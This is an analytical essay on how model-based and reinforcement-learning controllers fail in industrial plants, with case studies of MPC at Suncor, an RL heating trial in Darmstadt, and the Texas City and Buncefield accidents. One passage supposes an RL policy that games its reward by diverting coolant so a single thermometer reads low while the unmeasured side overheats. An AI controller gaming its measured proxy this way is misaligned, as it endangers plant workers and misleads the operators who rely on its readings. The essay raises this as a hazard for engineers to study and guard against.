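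Sanborn, in *Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control*, had already developed a method that ranks inputs by their independent influence and adjusts the gains of those with too little of it. Harb and colleagues set the cut-off at 5 per cent and checked cases with up to six missing measurements. They adjusted 20 of the 43 nonzero gains, by 5.2 per cent on average and 22.4 per cent at most.

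Harb and colleagues also found that the earlier method could introduce a serious error. In one case it would have changed a gain from 0.51 to −0.10, reversing the predicted effect of an input. The new version forbids changes of sign and lets engineers lock the gains they trust. It improved the model's gains, but they had not yet tested the repaired model in a simulation of the running controller, so they had not shown that it improves control.

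Gains are harder to check in a neural network because they vary with the operating point. Two inputs may have clearly different effects in normal operation but nearly the same effects during a startup. An engineer who checks the gains at one operating point may miss another where the optimizer finds a degree of freedom that exists in the model but not in the plant.

### The fast dynamics that Rohrs left out

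A model can correctly predict the final effect of every action and still fail because it leaves out a short delay. The best-known demonstration is in adaptive control, where the controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) tested algorithms whose proofs of stability assumed that the designer knew how complex the plant was.

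The controller in their main example assumed a simple plant with output y and control action u:

dy/dt = −y + 2u.

The true plant had an extra, heavily damped part between the action and this equation. In the notation engineers use for such systems, the two plants were

assumed: 2 / (s + 1)

true: 2 / (s + 1) × 229 / (s² + 30s + 229).

The extra part delays slow changes by only about 0.13 seconds, and the plant takes several seconds to settle, so most engineers would be tempted to leave it out.

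The difference between the assumed plant and the true one changes how much feedback the controller can apply before the plant becomes unstable. The controller multiplies the measured output by a feedback gain and subtracts the result from its action. On the assumed plant, any positive gain is stable, and a higher one makes the response faster. On the true plant, a gain above about 17 causes growing oscillations in the output. An optimizer that used the assumed plant as its simulator could raise the gain past this limit, because the simulated response would stay stable and keep getting faster.

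The controller started with a feedback gain of 0.65, well within the stable range. Rohrs and colleagues then asked the output to follow the signal

0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t).

At this frequency, about 2.6 cycles a second, the true plant responds half a cycle late, so each correction reinforces the error it was meant to reduce. The oscillation and the controller's gains grew, and the system became unstable within 20 seconds. The system stayed stable with a slightly larger signal at half the frequency.

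An engineer can avoid sending a plant such a signal, but can't keep out every disturbance. The controller changes each gain at a rate proportional to the tracking error times the signal that the gain multiplies. If a disturbance puts a wave of size a into the error and a wave of size c at the same frequency into the signal, their product has an average of

½ ac cos φ,

where φ is the difference in timing between the waves. This average adds up, so the gain keeps drifting. In one simulation with a constant target and a small, slow wave as the disturbance, the output seemed to settle while the feedback gain drifted for hundreds of seconds. Then the system became unstable. Halving the disturbance makes this take four times as long, so a short trial with small disturbances could look perfect.

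### How adaptive-control researchers replied

The 1983 report concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods unless someone solved this problem. But in the journal version, Rohrs and colleagues (1985) accepted that engineers might consider these algorithms where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" could guarantee stability. They also discussed a proposed remedy, varying the target enough for the controller to learn the right gains, but warned that the variation must be mostly slow and also strong enough to outweigh the disturbances.

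Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, published a reply alongside the 1985 paper in which he accepted the simulations and explained the drift. When the target is constant, many pairs of gains produce the same output, so the data can't show which pair is right, and a small disturbance can push the gains along the whole line of these pairs. He summed up his advice as "don't fit a model to bad data". He recommended monitoring whether the signals contain enough information and, if they don't, having the controller either add small test movements or stop adapting.

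Other researchers changed the adaptation rules. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) write in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that most of the repairs from the 1980s and 1990s had only qualitative or local guarantees. They use projection, which stops a gain at a preset boundary. They prove that every signal stays bounded, whatever the target, for plants with one state and a class of missing dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a similar method in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* for linear plants whose states can all be measured.

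In Rohrs's example, limiting the feedback gain to 10 would stop the drift well before 17. But an engineer can calculate the figure of 17 only by knowing the dynamics that the model leaves out, or at least how large their effect could be. "Bounded" means only that the signals don't grow without limit, so a bounded pressure can still be high enough to burst a vessel.

Better models have not eliminated the problem. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) still calls it extremely important in practice to assess how such controllers cope with dynamics missing from their models. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* notes that practically useful stability margins remained an open problem long after researchers had laid the theory's foundations. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a trade-off for neural networks. A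 larger network may fit the plant better but can also react more sharply to small changes, and the controller may then tolerate less of the remaining error.

Most learned controllers in industrial plants keep their policy fixed between updates, so their gains can't drift from minute to minute as Rohrs's did. But a policy trained on a simulator that omits the delay may still react too strongly to be stable on the real plant.

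### Actions that the records do not cover

A model fitted to plant records can be accurate within the range they cover but wrong at the settings an optimizer chooses outside it. Suppose a reaction gives off 100 kilowatts of heat at 80 °C, and the heat doubles with every 10 degrees. The records cover only 80 to 90 °C, and a straight line through the values at those two temperatures is never more than about 6 per cent off between them. At 110 °C, the line predicts 400 kilowatts, which is within the cooling system's capacity of 500. The reaction would actually give off 800 kilowatts, so the reactor would keep getting hotter.

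An optimizer that earns more at higher temperatures will head straight for the region where the line is wrong, unless a limit stops it.

A combination of settings can also be new even when each setting is familiar. If operators have always raised the feed and the cooling together, the records contain no case of high feed with low cooling, and they don't show the separate effect of each. A model in which feed adds a lot of heat and cooling removes a lot can fit the records as well as one in which both do very little. An optimizer using the second model could cut the cooling to save pumping power, because the model would predict almost no risk.

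Skilled operators can make the records even more misleading. If they increase the cooling whenever the reactor runs hot, the records will show the strongest cooling alongside the highest temperatures. A model that learns only this association predicts that less cooling will make the reactor cooler. The cooling-plant models whose predictions did not depend on the proposed actions had a milder form of this fault.

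In RL, errors about unfamiliar actions can also accumulate. The algorithm estimates an action's value partly from its estimate for the best action in the next state, and that estimate is likely to be too high for the reasons above. If each step adds an overestimate of 1 and is weighted at 99 per cent of the step before, the total overestimate can reach 100. DeepThermal uses data checks to try to keep its policy away from actions with unreliable estimates.

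### Wear that costs nothing in the objective

Even a perfect model can lead to bad control if the objective leaves out a cost. O'Connor and colleagues note that using an input with a very small effect may still improve the economic objective, because the objective includes no cost for moving that input. In a real plant, the omitted cost includes valve wear from moving the input.

For example, a controller might save $300 a day by adjusting a valve every minute instead of every 15 minutes, as operators did. If the valve lasts for a million movements, its life falls from about 28 years to less than two. By the time it fails, the controller has saved about $208,000. If the failure stops production and costs $400,000, the owner has lost money overall, even though every monthly report before then showed a saving.

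Corrosion is harder to include because its cost depends on what happens later. A slightly higher temperature may cost a few thousand dollars in lost metal or lead to a fire, depending on whether inspectors find the thin section in time. Engineers can instead limit the temperature with an integrity operating window, but the optimizer will then probably make the pipe corrode at close to the highest rate the window allows.

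### Satisfying the sensor instead of the limit

Suppose the analyzer on the methanol column from the first section, with its limit of 2 per cent water, reads 0.2 percentage points too low. Operators who keep the reading at 1.5 are producing 1.7 per cent, so their margin covers the error. An optimizer that keeps the same analyzer's reading at 1.95 is producing 2.15 per cent, which is over the limit, all day.

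Slow sensor drift can be hard to see on the operator's screen. If a thermometer's reading falls 1 degree further below the true temperature each month, the controller adds heat to keep the reading at its setpoint, so the temperature trend stays flat while the real temperature rises by 12 degrees in a year. Higher fuel use or a heating valve that is further open than it used to be may reveal the drift. An ordinary PID loop has the same weakness, but an optimizer is more likely to have put the setpoint close to the limit.

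A learned controller can also find actions that change a reading more than the condition it is meant to measure. In a reactor packed with catalyst, with one thermometer on the left side, the controller could lower the reading by diverting coolant from the right side to the left, which would make the right side hotter. A policy rewarded for output and penalized for measured temperature could learn this by trial and error, on the plant or in a simulator detailed enough to include both sides. More thermometers would help, especially if the controller had to keep the highest reading within limits, not just the average.

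### What the remedies leave unsolved

Pessimistic predictions like BCOOLER's penalize uncertainty, which makes the optimizer less likely to pick overrated actions. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar actions, subtracting three standard deviations lowers the best familiar prediction from 0.3 to about 0, and the best unfamiliar one from 1.2 to −1.8, so the optimizer picks a familiar action. This works only if the model's uncertainty estimates are high where its predictions are poor, and too large a penalty rules out improvements on what operators already do.

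Smith and Winkler's own remedy was to combine each prediction with a prior estimate of what is plausible, so that a surprisingly good result counts for less. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. He suggests setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the action that can withstand the largest error before it falls short. For a single action, this robustness is

(predicted result − required result) / error scale.

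Suppose an optimizer scores each action by subtracting the saving the owner requires from the predicted saving, then dividing by the prediction's error scale. Action A has a predicted saving of 5 per cent and an error scale of 4 percentage points. Action B has a predicted saving of 3 per cent and an error scale of 1 point. If the owner requires a saving of 1 per cent, A scores 1 and B scores 2, so the optimizer chooses B. If the owner requires 2.8 per cent, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.2, so it chooses A. An ambitious savings target can therefore lead the optimizer to choose the action with the less reliable prediction.

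Training on varied simulators removes freedoms that exist in only some of them. If half the simulators give the second valve a gain of 1.02 and half give it 0.98, opposed moves of size a leave an average squared error of

0.01 + 0.0004a²

in output two. The best choice is a = 0, so the policy learns to leave that freedom alone. The plant loses some control if the gain really is 1.02. The larger problem is that engineers can vary only what they have thought of. A thousand versions of Rohrs's assumed plant, each with a different gain, would all lack the same delay.

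Testing a controller in a more detailed simulator can give little warning that it will fail on real equipment. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained one controller for a pendulum on a cart with a detailed model and another with a simplified one. Both kept the pendulum upright in the detailed simulator. The main sign of trouble with the second was that the cart swung slightly past its 0.2-metre limit, but that controller then failed on the physical equipment. Xu and Tran recommend checking which of the model's parameters affect its behavior most, so that engineers know which ones to measure carefully.

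Plant tests can provide those measurements, but the usual tests are inefficient when gains are nearly collinear. Suppose each measured change in output two has a random error of 0.05. To tell a gain of 1.02 from one of 0.98 by moving one valve at a time, engineers would need about 50 one-unit tests of each valve. A single test that moves one valve by −5 and the other by +5 gives the same confidence, because output two rises by 0.1 with one gain and falls by 0.1 with the other. But engineers would think to run that test only if they already suspected the problem. They also can't test the conditions they most want to avoid.

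Online correction compares each prediction with the next measurement and adjusts the model. The simplest form adds the latest error to the next prediction. This removes a constant offset but makes the valve example worse, because there the model has the direction of the effect wrong. Relearning the gains could fix that, but only if the data contain enough information, as Åström pointed out, and a good controller keeps the plant so steady that the data contain little. Online correction doesn't help with an inaccurate sensor either. If a thermometer reads 3 degrees low, the corrected model will learn to predict the low reading.

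## What has gone wrong when optimizers controlled real equipment?

Most of the documented failures in production plants involve conventional model predictive control and plant-wide optimizers, because refineries have used them for decades. These failures usually reduce profit or product quality. One of the most detailed accounts of a learned controller giving disappointing results comes from a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The controller had cut heating costs in simulation, but on the real system it raised them slightly and kept the heat supply less steady.

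### Chasing changes in the crude

*Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (2016) examines the optimizers on crude distillation units at two Brazilian refineries. These optimizers first adjust a physical model of the unit until it matches recent measurements, then search the adjusted model for the most profitable setpoints and send those to an MPC. The optimizer with the most data had a model of about 100,000 equations.

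The refinery's optimizer ran 1,000 times in three months, but it fitted its model to the measurements in only 59.7 per cent of those runs. Even when the fit succeeded, its estimates of the crude's boiling range commonly jumped by as much as 20 per cent between runs an hour or two apart, although the refinery changed its crude only about once a week.

One reason may be that the model described only steady operation, so the software had to wait for the unit to settle before using its data. It checked for this with a statistical test, to which engineers could add a tolerance. With their settings, the measurements passed almost all the time, but without the tolerance they almost never passed. In at least one period, the software treated a flow as steady while it was still changing.

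Every successful run predicted a higher profit, because the optimizer chose the setpoints with the highest predicted profit. The median predicted gain was only 0.01 per cent. More than half the time, the profit that the next run calculated from new measurements was lower than predicted. Both profit figures came from the optimizer's own model, so they don't show how much money the refinery gained or lost, but they suggest that many of the setpoint changes were reactions to noise.

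The same thing can happen inside an MPC, where one part chooses economic targets and another moves the plant toward them. In a master's thesis, Nikandrov (2007) cites research in which the targets varied so much that they made the MPC's control worse.

### A worn valve at Suncor

In *Performance Assessment and Model Validation of Two Industrial MPC Controllers*, Jiang, Shah and colleagues studied two MPCs at Suncor Energy in Fort McMurray, Canada. One controlled a unit that uses hydrogen to remove sulfur from kerosene. The controller worked well from May 2005 until late 2006. After that, it could not always keep the plant within its limits, and operators sometimes switched it off.

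In two days of data, the controller's targets for its three inputs were at a limit about 99.9, 98 and 75 per cent of the time, which left it little room to respond to a disturbance. The limits may have been too tight, but Suncor may have needed some of them for safety.

The controller also disturbed the plant in a repeating cycle. A valve that regulated the liquid level in a vessel had developed backlash, or slack, so it didn't respond properly to small changes in its signal. The valve's PID loop could not hold the level steady, and the valve's opening repeatedly fell below the minimum set in the MPC. Each time, the MPC moved its inputs to bring the valve back into range. This pushed two other measurements past their limits, because engineers had given them a lower priority. Once the valve was back in range, the MPC returned its inputs to the most profitable positions and the cycle began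 again.

The MPC's model did not include the backlash, which had developed after commissioning. Jiang and colleagues found the cause by checking which variable moved first before each violation and comparing the level loop with a similar one that worked well. A test for sticking valves had found nothing wrong. Suncor could not replace the valve until its next maintenance shutdown. Jiang and colleagues don't estimate what the problem cost.

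Suncor's other MPC, on a naphtha unit, mostly helped. Over seven days with it on, the variance of seven of the eight outputs was between 6 and 94 per cent lower than over the previous eight days, when it was off. The variance of the eighth, a low-priority temperature, tripled. An MPC should move variation to where it does the least harm, but engineers have to specify where that is.

### The wrong hydrocarbon on target

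*Troubleshooting a Depentanizer MPC Controller with Rigorous Process Models* (2013) describes a column where the toxic benzene in the top product had to stay within specification. After installing a new analyzer, engineers started controlling cyclopentane instead of benzene, which boils 55 °F higher. They then added an MPC, which worked well for several months. Eventually operators reported that benzene was sometimes out of specification even though cyclopentane was well controlled.

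The engineers ran tests to model the benzene and changed the controls, but this did not work well because they had not yet found the cause. Laboratory data and a detailed physical model later showed that the composition of the feed had changed, so the same cyclopentane reading could correspond to more benzene.

A more accurate model of cyclopentane would not have prevented this mistake, because the controller was already meeting its target. The result was off-specification product. If the target had been a proxy for a safety limit, such as the maximum temperature of a tube with no sensor, the same mistake could have damaged equipment.

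### Why operators switch optimizers off

In *Switching off*, Boder describes an optimizer for a refinery's catalytic cracking unit that operators had kept switched off for a long time. It coordinated controllers on the reactor and several columns. Operators had gradually narrowed the permitted ranges of most variables until the optimizer had almost no freedom. Boder, a consultant with 39 years' experience, has seen this problem more often than any other with such controllers.

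Operators also switch optimizers off because the model has drifted, an important limit is missing, or they prefer to run the unit themselves. They may switch off an entire large controller when only one part is causing trouble. In mining, too, operators disable the controller on a mill or flotation circuit when the ore changes and the model's predictions get worse, according to *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing* by Mipac, a consultancy that sells help with such systems.

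The same investment can fail repeatedly. Oil & Gas Journal reports that companies may shut off and recommission a controller several times, and that within five years they often start a project much like the original.

Switching off an optimizer gives up its efficiency gains but may make the plant safer. An operator who narrows the optimizer's range may know about a limit that the engineers left out, or may just be used to running the unit that way. The percentage of time a controller is on doesn't show which is true, so owners would need to record the reason each time someone switches it off.

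Accounts of companies abandoning an RL controller in a production plant seem much rarer, perhaps because few plants have tried one or because companies seldom announce failures.

### A heating network in Darmstadt

The Technical University of Darmstadt's ETA Research Factory has a heating network much like those in ordinary factories. Two gas-fired generators produce heat and electricity, and a boiler produces only heat. A storage tank can take in or release heat on command, but a smaller buffer between the heat producers and the users cannot be controlled directly. The network should supply heat at 70 °C when the factory is producing and at 55 °C when it only has to heat the building.

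Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, report what happened when an RL controller ran this network. Every three minutes, the controller turned each generator and the boiler off or on at one of two setpoints, and set the storage tank to charge, discharge or idle, choosing from 81 possible combinations. The existing control system still operated the pumps and valves, and a conventional rule-based controller took over if the temperature in the middle of the buffer left its permitted range. Once a generator started, the software kept it running for at least three hours.

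The controller learned on a physical simulator that the researchers had calibrated with measurements from the factory. In a two-day check, the simulated totals were within 6 per cent of the real figure for electricity and 5 per cent for gas. But several of the calibrated values were at the edge of their permitted ranges. This often means the fitting procedure is compensating for something missing from the model, and Lademann and colleagues take it as a sign of unresolved mismatch or measurement errors.

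The reward combined operating costs with penalties for low temperatures, frequent starts and short runs. The researchers then compared RL with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three days on the real network:

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: RL | Real network: rules | Real network: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
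| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average generator run (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Carbon dioxide (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, RL cut costs by 18 per cent and supplied heat slightly closer to the target temperature. On the real network, it cost almost 4 per cent more than the rules, and the temperature shortfall was more than three times as large. Its only advantage there was about 1 per cent less carbon dioxide.

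In both settings, the controller kept the storage tank active all the time, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never used the second generator. Using the tank constantly steadied the network by increasing the amount of hot water in circulation, but it didn't take advantage of changing electricity prices, a main reason for having the tank. A better policy would have run the generators when electricity was expensive and stored the heat for later.

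Lademann and colleagues suspect three causes. The controller received no forecasts of demand or prices. The weights in the reward may not have encouraged long-term savings enough. The training may also have discounted future savings too heavily. The paper doesn't give the discount factor, but at 0.99 per three-minute step, a saving one day (480 steps) ahead would count for less than 1 per cent of its value.

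### What the Darmstadt result can show

These causes could explain why the controller missed some savings. They can't explain why it beat the rules in simulation but lost to them on the factory's real network, because it behaved in much the same way in both.

One possibility is that the simulator understated the losses from switching the tank between charging and discharging. Hot water floats above cold water in such a tank, and frequent switching could mix the layers, leaving lukewarm water that is less useful for heating. If the simulator underestimated this mixing, the controller would have learned to rely on a benefit that did not exist. Such an error would be hard to detect because the tank has only three temperature sensors, and Lademann and colleagues say its state of charge can't be determined accurately.

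However, the study did not test this explanation. The researchers could replay the controller's real actions in the simulator and find where the predicted temperatures first diverge from the measured ones. They could then correct that part of the simulator, retrain the controller and check whether it still switches the tank so often. The existing results show that the controller's performance transferred poorly to the real system, but not that the controller exploited a particular flaw in the model.

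The comparison on the real network is also short. The researchers controlled the heat demand and the factory's electricity use, but not the state of the network at the start of each run. A controller that starts with a hot tank needs to produce less heat, which could easily affect a cost difference of only 0.3 cents. The larger temperature shortfall is harder to explain this way, though it also comes from only three days.

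Nobody reported any damage. Lademann and colleagues describe the operation as stable but do not report how often the rule-based controller had to take over. They noticed the poor performance because they also ran the rules under similar conditions. Without that comparison, a cost of 8.6 cents could have looked like a success, because the rules cost 8.8 cents in simulation.

The same group tested an MPC and a market-based controller on this network, and the results are in a public dataset, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*. Other researchers can therefore check whether the simulator also overestimated the performance of controllers that had not learned from it by trial and error.

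A field test in a less hazardous setting, home heating and cooling, had some of the same problems. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning took less engineering work, but model predictive control performed better once the comparison accounted for comfort in the home. The practical difficulties included starting the learned controller safely and a mismatch between the actions it chose and what the equipment did.

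### Failures that stayed in simulation

Simulated failures are weaker evidence about real plants, but they can show whether a learned controller beats simple rules even when its simulator is perfect. In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) trained RL controllers on a simulated recycling plant that sorts material and presses it into bales. They compared these controllers with simple rules that favored the most common material on the belt and pressed the fullest container whenever a press was free.

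All the RL controllers did much worse than these rules at first. They improved greatly when the software blocked invalid actions, such as using a press that was already busy, but the rules still earned the highest reward. Each controller had only 100,000 training steps, so longer training might have changed the ranking. The controllers trained and ran in the same simulator, so a mismatch between the simulator and a real plant can't explain why they did worse than the rules.

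Good results in simulation are weak evidence that the mismatch between simulator and plant has been fixed. The simulated results at Darmstadt looked good too. *A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm for process control* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adjusts simulated states to resemble those of the real plant before the controller learns from them. It reports a 2 per cent improvement in squared error, but that result comes from a simulated roasting process.

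### Has a learned controller caused an accident?

News coverage does not appear to include any accident at a hazardous plant that investigators blamed on a learned controller. This finding does not rest on a search of official accident records, which could contain cases that journalists missed. Those records include the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's published investigations, the European Commission's eMARS database of major industrial accidents, and the French government's broader ARIA database. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, could easily miss the same cases because it relies heavily on press coverage.

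Even a thorough search could miss an accident if reports of it described only what happened to the equipment. For example, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) summarizes the Board's findings on an explosion at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, in June 2025. Valves opened inadvertently, and flammable gas flowed back into a furnace and exploded, causing $95 million in damage. This is not a suspected AI accident, but if a learned controller ever opened the wrong valve, a summary could use the same words, and a search for "machine learning" would not find it.

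Indirect effects would be even harder to trace. If a controller ran a pipe slightly too hot for years, investigators might record the resulting leak as corrosion. Companies also don't usually publish their trips and near misses, which are much more common than major accidents.

Conversely, *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* notes that plants sometimes unfairly blame advanced control for an incident and then disable it. To settle such cases, investigators would need a record of every action the controller proposed, every action the plant carried out, and the limits in force at the time.

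The simplest explanation for the lack of known accidents is that few hazardous plants use learned controllers. Suppose 20 plants had each run one for three years, and each controller caused a serious accident once every 1,000 years on average. The expected number of accidents would be 0.06, and the chance of none would be 94 per cent, even though the accident rate would be 100 times the target of one in 100,000 years used in the earlier reactor example.

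### How long a clean record would have to be

A simple formula gives the highest accident rate that is still consistent with a clean record. If accidents happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of having none in T years is

e^(−λT).

The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

For the four-year record at Yokkaichi, this formula gives the bound of 0.75 a year mentioned earlier. The true rate there may be thousands of times lower.

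Owners would need 1,500 plant-years (one plant running for one year) without an accident to show that the accident rate is below 1 in 500 a year, the break-even point in the earlier cost example. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 a year would take 300,000 plant-years without an accident, or 3,000 years at 100 plants. A single accident during that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 plant-years.

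Years of operation at other plants count as evidence only if the plants are comparable. A controller's good record on a butadiene column is little evidence of how it will perform on a crude unit, which has different hazards and faults. Retraining the controller can also make its earlier record less relevant, and time when it was switched off should not count.

Owners can get useful evidence much sooner by counting demands on the safety system instead of accidents. The reactor calculation assumed that the controller would cause a demand no more than once in ten years. Thirty plant-years without a demand would support that assumption with 95 per cent confidence, and 30 comparable plants could accumulate them in one year. The trip and the relief valve, which technicians can test separately, would have to reduce the risk by the remaining factor of 10,000.

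## Would trips, alarms and operators stop a controller's mistake?

Often they would. A trip with its own pressure sensor and valve closes the reactor's feed at 13 bar whether the pressure rose because of a stuck valve, a tired operator or a neural network with a poor model of the plant. Engineers can design and test the trip without knowing how the controller works, so the owner doesn't have to trust the controller. This independence is the best argument for allowing learned controllers into hazardous plants.

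The argument depends on four conditions. The trip must not be needed too often. No single fault can be able to disable both the controller and the trip. The danger must show up in a measurement that has a trip limit, and somebody must keep the protective equipment working. Several of these conditions failed in two accidents in 2005, at Texas City and at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, though neither involved a learned controller.

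### More demands on the same trip

In the earlier reactor example, the controller caused one demand in ten years and the plant had one accident in 100,000 years. If a learned controller causes a demand every year instead, the expected number of accidents a year is

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000 years. The trip and relief valve are as reliable as before, but accidents are ten times as frequent. An owner who looked only at the trip's test records would see no change.

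More frequent testing can make up for this. HSE's rule of thumb, to test ten times as often as the trip has to act, would now require ten tests a year. If the tests find every fault, the trip's probability of failure on demand falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the accident rate returns to one in 100,000 years. But technicians usually have to bypass the trip or stop the feed during a test, so ten tests a year would add costs and risks.

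A trip that works perfectly can still lead to danger, because the plant has to start up again afterwards. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, in 1996 Amoco, which then owned the Texas City refinery, analyzed 15 years of operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startup than during normal operation.

A learned controller might also cause fewer demands than the controller it replaces. If it caused one demand in 30 years, the reactor's accident rate would fall by two-thirds.

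### When control and protection share a part

Suppose the owner saves money by letting the reactor's trip use the controller's temperature sensor. If the sensor reads too low, the controller cuts the cooling water and the trip does nothing, because it receives the same low reading. That leaves only the relief valve to prevent an accident. If the controller still failed once in ten years, and 1 in 20 of those failures began this way, the accident rate would be about six times the original figure, or one accident in 17,000 years.

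Other shared parts cause the same problem. A trip that relies on the control valve can't stop the feed if that valve has stuck open. A power cut can stop the cooling pump and the trip's logic together, which is why engineers fit valves that a spring closes when the power fails. If the controller's network also allows changes to the safety system, a software error or an intruder could raise a trip point.

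Learned controllers can be harder to keep separate from trips because they use so many sensors, up to 930 on the Kawasaki crude unit. Engineers may want to include the trip's own sensors, which are often the best maintained in the plant. Sending the controller a one-way copy of the signal doesn't stop the trip from working, but a sensor that reads low will then give the controller and the trip the same wrong reading.

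### Damage that crosses no trip limit

Corrosion can thin a pipe for years without causing a trip, which is why plants also set integrity operating windows. Repeated heating and cooling can also crack metal through fatigue, even if every temperature is within limits. Suppose a welded joint can survive 20,000 swings of 30 °C. With one swing a day, it lasts about 55 years. A controller that follows hourly electricity prices might cause eight swings a day, and the joint would last less than seven years.

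Catalyst also deteriorates while the plant runs within normal limits. As it ages, less of the feed reacts at a given temperature, so an optimizer set to maintain output raises the temperature. The extra heat usually ages the catalyst faster, and the optimizer has to raise the temperature again. At first this only costs money, but it becomes dangerous if a hot spot develops between two thermometers.

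Readings that are each normal can be dangerous in combination. Suppose a controller saves steam by running the example reactor cool while keeping the feed at its usual rate. Less of the feed reacts, so unreacted liquid accumulates while the temperature and pressure look safe. When the reactor warms up, this liquid starts to react. The trip closes the feed valves at 13 bar, but the engineers assumed that the liquid already in the vessel would add only another 1.2 bar. If there is three times as much liquid as they assumed, and the pressure rise is proportional, the pressure would rise to 16.6 bar without relief. The vessel's design pressure is 15 bar, so its safety depends on the relief valve.

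A trip based on the estimated amount of unreacted liquid could prevent this, but engineers will install one only if they have thought of the scenario. A HAZOP team usually considers one deviation at a time, so it can easily miss a combination that no operator has ever tried.

### Texas City: a falling reading in a filling column

The column at Texas City had a level transmitter, two high-level alarms and a sight glass for checking the level by eye, but no automatic shutdown for high level. The transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom of the 170-foot column. The first alarm, which used the transmitter's signal, sounded at 3:09 a.m. when the reading reached 72 per cent. The second had its own switch and should have sounded at 78 per cent, but worn, misaligned parts had jammed it. An operator kept filling the column until the reading was 99 per cent, and the next shift added more.

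The transmitter worked by measuring how much the liquid buoyed up a hanging weight. Once the liquid covered the weight completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density and no longer on its level. Nobody had calibrated the instrument for this liquid at its operating temperature. As the furnace heated the liquid and made it less dense, the reading fell while the column filled:

| Time | Level shown | Actual level |
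|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8.0 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The sight glass was too dirty to read. The operator's screen showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it, so the imbalance was easy to miss. A high-level alarm on the drum that received the overflow failed because its float was damaged.

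Poor upkeep explains much of this. The day before, a supervisor had told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was not enough time before the startup. BP also had a program meant to record when a unit went outside its operating limits, but nobody had turned on its reporting feature. The program had no upper limit for the level in this column, although most earlier startups of the unit had produced high levels there.

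An independent trip would probably have prevented the explosion. In 1994, operators at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery had overfilled a column in much the same way, and HSE then recommended an automatic safeguard, such as one that shuts off the feed. Replacing the level sensor alone might not have been enough. In December 2005, a column at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled after a newly installed level transmitter failed.

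### Buncefield: a trip disabled by its own test lever

Buncefield had an automatic shutdown. On the night of December 10, 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report by Britain's major-hazard regulators, the tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning. Three alarms depended on that gauge, so none of them sounded. A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves, but it wasn't working either.

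Petrol began to overflow at 5:37. It formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 6:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, probably in part because it happened early on a Sunday.

The switch had a lever that technicians raised to test it. Afterwards they were supposed to padlock the lever in a horizontal position, because the switch was disabled if the lever dropped any lower. The manufacturer had not made this clear to the company that installed the switch. The installer's staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and they left it off.

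The usual calculation of a trip's reliability assumes that the trip works immediately after each test, but a test can leave it disabled. If one test in 20 leaves the reactor's trip disabled until the next test, the trip's probability of failure on demand rises from 0.01 to about 0.06. Testing more often would not reduce the risk that comes from the tests themselves.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they didn't always log the fault. The operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck. The site therefore depended more heavily on the switch, and staff didn't know it was disabled.

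On the night of the accident, the level reading did not change for two and a half hours while petrol flowed in. About 1.4 million litres would have entered the tank in that time at 550 cubic metres an hour, the flow before a late increase to 900. Software that compared the flow with the level could have detected the fault long before the tank overflowed, and later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the two disagreed. But the supervisors had no direct reading of the flow in the pipeline that fed the tank. The emergency stop button on their screen would not have helped, because nobody had ever connected it.

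### Alarms that become routine

Buncefield's supervisors used the alarms to decide when to stop filling a tank. When storage was short, they sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm and occasionally the "high-high" alarm. Human Reliability's *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response* mentions a similar habit at the Longford gas plant in Australia, which routinely ran beyond its alarm points before it exploded in 1998.

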